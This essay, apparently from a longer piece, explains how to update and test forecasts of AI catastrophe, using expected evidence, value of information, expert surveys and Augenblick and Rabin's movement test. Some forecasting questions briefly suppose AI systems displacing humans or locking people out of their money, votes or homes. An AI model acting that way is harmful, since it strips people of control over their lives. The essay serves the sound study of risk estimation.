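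Conservation of expected evidence partly explains why the figure is so small. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, each person's average later estimate equals their current one, so the average gap between them can't shrink. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of an informative question, which can be treated as a single question. A concerned expert at 25% would fall to 6.2% on a yes and rise to 29.7% on a no. A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.37% on a yes and fall to 0.41% on a no. Both give a yes a 20% chance. A yes would narrow the gap between them from 24 points to 2.8, but a no would widen it to 29.3, so the weighted average is still 24 points. They could expect a smaller gap only if they disagreed about how likely the answers are.

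The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned expert thought it would happen by 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450, so events before 2030 could hardly settle the disagreement. Both groups did find questions about whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk highly informative. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues might have learned something new, but when everyone in a community takes cues from everyone else, its views can drift for no outside reason. Ruth left such questions off her list.

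In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the researchers never measured how the cruxes were correlated, so they don't know how people would react in 2030 to several answers at once. Ruth's second table is meant to avoid that problem on a small scale.

### Choosing questions worth the trouble

A question is useful if the forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. The researchers call this its value of information. It combines the size of each possible change with its probability, so a shattering event that is almost certain not to happen may score low. In the version used in the second project, the distance between an old estimate p and a new one q is

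D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

a standard measure known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average distance the forecaster expects to move:

VOI = P(E) × D(P(H|E), P(H)) + P(not-E) × D(P(H|not-E), P(H)).

A question's score is easier to interpret as a percentage of the maximum possible score, which is the value of an oracle revealing whether the catastrophe will happen. The concerned expert's question above scores about 5% and the sceptic's about 9%.

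By this measure, "will the labs race?" was not a very good question for Ruth. With her original figures, it scores 2.4%, while learning which of the four race levels she was in would have scored 13.9%. Her four questions for 2027 score between 0.2% and 0.9%, with the one about a release against an evaluator's advice scoring highest, so she should expect to learn little from a year of watching the labs.

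The second project looked for better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. A team turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used those quick judgments to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question.

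On average, McCaslin and colleagues' new questions resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets (p = 0.025). The new questions still averaged only 1.2% of the maximum score, while the popular ones about chess and AI-made films scored 0.00%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new questions had mostly been screened for informativeness and the others were picked for popularity. The highest-scoring question for 2030 asked about AI systems locking large numbers of people out of their money, votes or homes. It ranked first because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the forecast it was meant to inform from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

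Forecasters found the conditional estimates hard. Their first answers often exceeded the maximum possible value of P(H|E), which is P(H) divided by P(E), and the survey software was set up to flag these answers for revision. Practice with the numbers may also have changed opinions. When seven of the superforecasters later estimated sixteen combinations of four events, two had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the previous summer, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the news or the exercise caused these changes.

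One question in the main survey was about an AI arms race by 2030. It would resolve yes if the American and Chinese governments each spent at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over some two-year period, while their researchers collaborated much less and their economies stayed comparable in size. It would also resolve yes if private investment in AI reached 0.5% of world output and no technology company was dominant. Superforecasters and concerned experts both put the probability of a yes at just under 40%. A yes would have left the superforecasters' estimates unchanged on average, and raised the experts' by about a tenth.

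The question covers money and competition but not giving up safety for speed, so it doesn't show that racing is irrelevant to anyone's estimate. The experts reacted far more strongly to a question for 2070 in which spending on computing is high, specialists agree that making AI safe is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention. Their estimates would have risen fourfold, though only four experts answered the first question and five the second, and the second also includes bad news about the technical problem. The interviews also produced a question directly about lab conduct, on whether developers would ignore people worried about existential risk. A lab could meet part of that question's conditions by having fewer than 5% of its research staff working mainly on relevant safety topics. The question didn't make the shorter list, so nobody gave it more than a snap judgment.

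### One person's list

Carlsmith's essay prompted one forum writer to try the exercise alone. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written around October 2023, lists expectations for the following year or so, with a note under each on what the writer should conclude if it turned out wrong. The writer called the forecasts "speculative and imprecise", and gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt responsible scaling policies of some kind by the end of 2024. If they didn't, that would be a "medium update" towards worry.

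OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If documents like these count as responsible scaling policies "of some kind", the forecast came true months before its deadline.

The writer didn't say how much less worried this should make anyone, but we can work it out once "medium" has a number. If a failure would have added 5 points, then success should have removed 5 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 2 points. Someone who planned to worry more if the labs failed, but didn't worry less when they succeeded, would have made the same mistake as Ruth in the bottom row of her table.

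Elsewhere the writer expected to become "a bit more worried" about people misusing AI, and said that strong rules against releasing powerful models openly would be reassuring. The writer didn't say how likely such rules were or how much they would reassure, so readers can't tell whether the possible decrease in worry balances the expected increase.

The list also included an exception. The writer noted that a failure to adopt safety policies would matter much less if making models larger stopped improving them. When a reader asked how likely that was, the writer put it at 5% to 10% for a near-complete halt and 10% to 20% for a weaker version, and thought strong evidence of either within a year was quite unlikely. The question was useful because people can use an exception with no probability attached to explain away almost any result.

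The writer also worried that the exercise might do harm. Election interference, for instance, seemed unlikely to change the writer's view of the larger risk, but it might happen in an unforeseen way that mattered, and a written commitment could make it harder to react properly. Ruth should therefore treat her table as a record of what she thought in December 2026, not as a promise. If a lab relaxes a safeguard in 2027 and her estimate is 55% instead of 44%, she can keep the 55% as long as she writes down what accounts for the 11-point difference. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check for their own participants, who could give new estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, for comparison with those their earlier answers implied.

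### Testing a series of past estimates

Many forecasters have no such table but have published an estimate every year or so. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how to test such a series without knowing the evidence behind it. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes between consecutive estimates. They measure the uncertainty of an estimate p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Whatever kind of evidence arrives, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

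Suppose you will toss two fair coins and want to know whether both will land heads. You start at 25%, where your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in your probability. Half the time the first coin lands tails and you drop to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise you rise to 50%, then move to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, the same as your initial uncertainty.

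The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

(2p − 1) × (p − p′).

Excess movement is positive when an estimate moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Its average is zero because, by conservation of expected evidence, the average of the new estimate, p′, is the current estimate, p.

Now take a forecaster whose published estimates of catastrophe were 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%.

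- Movement is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0375.
- Uncertainty went from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the reduction is −0.1575.
- Excess movement is 0.0375 − (−0.1575) = 0.195.

When her estimate was 10%, she should have expected a total movement of 0.09 before the truth was known. The movement so far is 0.0375, and from 45% she should expect another 0.2475. Together these come to 0.285, about three times what she should have expected at 10%.

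A single series of forecasts proves little, even one that looks as damning as this. By Carlsmith's rule, a rational forecaster at 10% may have up to a 22% chance of reaching 45% at some point. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, starting from 10%, total movement by the time the truth is known must exceed 1.64 to reject rationality with 95% confidence. A jump from 0% to 100% has a movement of only 1, so a forecaster's estimates would have to swing wildly to fail this test.

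People who rightly expected a race should also usually show positive excess. When the labs raced, Ruth went from 32.5% to 35%, slightly closer to 50%, for an excess of about 0.009. If they had held back, she would have dropped to 10%, for an excess of about −0.079. These cancel when weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. But an outsider applying the test would have a 90% chance of finding a small positive excess, even though Ruth had done nothing wrong. Averaging over a hundred worried forecasters wouldn't remove the excess, because they all watched the same race.

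The test works much better on many unrelated questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters whose estimates moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. So if the woman who went from 10% to 45% has also forecast elections and wars, her record on those would be a better guide to whether she overreacts than her five estimates of catastrophe.

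People may overreact to news when they forecast distant events. Augenblick and colleagues found that the forecasts implied by US stock market option prices moved too much in the months before an option expired, when each day's news was weak evidence about the final result. In the last two weeks, the excess disappeared or reversed. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are about an event decades away, and nearly all the daily news about it is weak evidence.

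Careless reporting can also produce excess movement. If someone's real opinion never changes but her stated estimates vary randomly around it, each change adds to the movement without reducing her uncertainty. With random errors of about 3 points, each new report adds 0.0018 on average, so after 20 further reports her total movement averages 0.036, nearly as much as that of the forecaster who climbed from 10% to 45%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, warns that such noise can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Augenblick and Rabin consider small errors harmless, but think very large ones are better treated as a fault worth detecting.

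The test is much worse at catching people who ignore evidence. An estimate that never changes has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so its excess is zero. A single series with too little movement also never proves that someone ignored evidence. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he makes none, an observer's confidence rises slightly each day, and the squares of these changes add up to almost nothing, even though the observer has gone from 50% to certainty without a mistake. The test also misses errors in updates from 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would pass.

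Colin, who was at 40% before Anthropic dropped its pledge and still at 40% after OpenAI paused its training, passes perfectly. A table like Ruth's would have been a harder test. In early 2025 he would have had to write down one estimate to hold if Anthropic kept its pledge and another to hold if it didn't. If he had written 40% for both, his listeners would have known from the start that the pledge didn't affect how worried he was. If he had written two different numbers, they could have asked him in February 2026 why he hadn't moved to the second.
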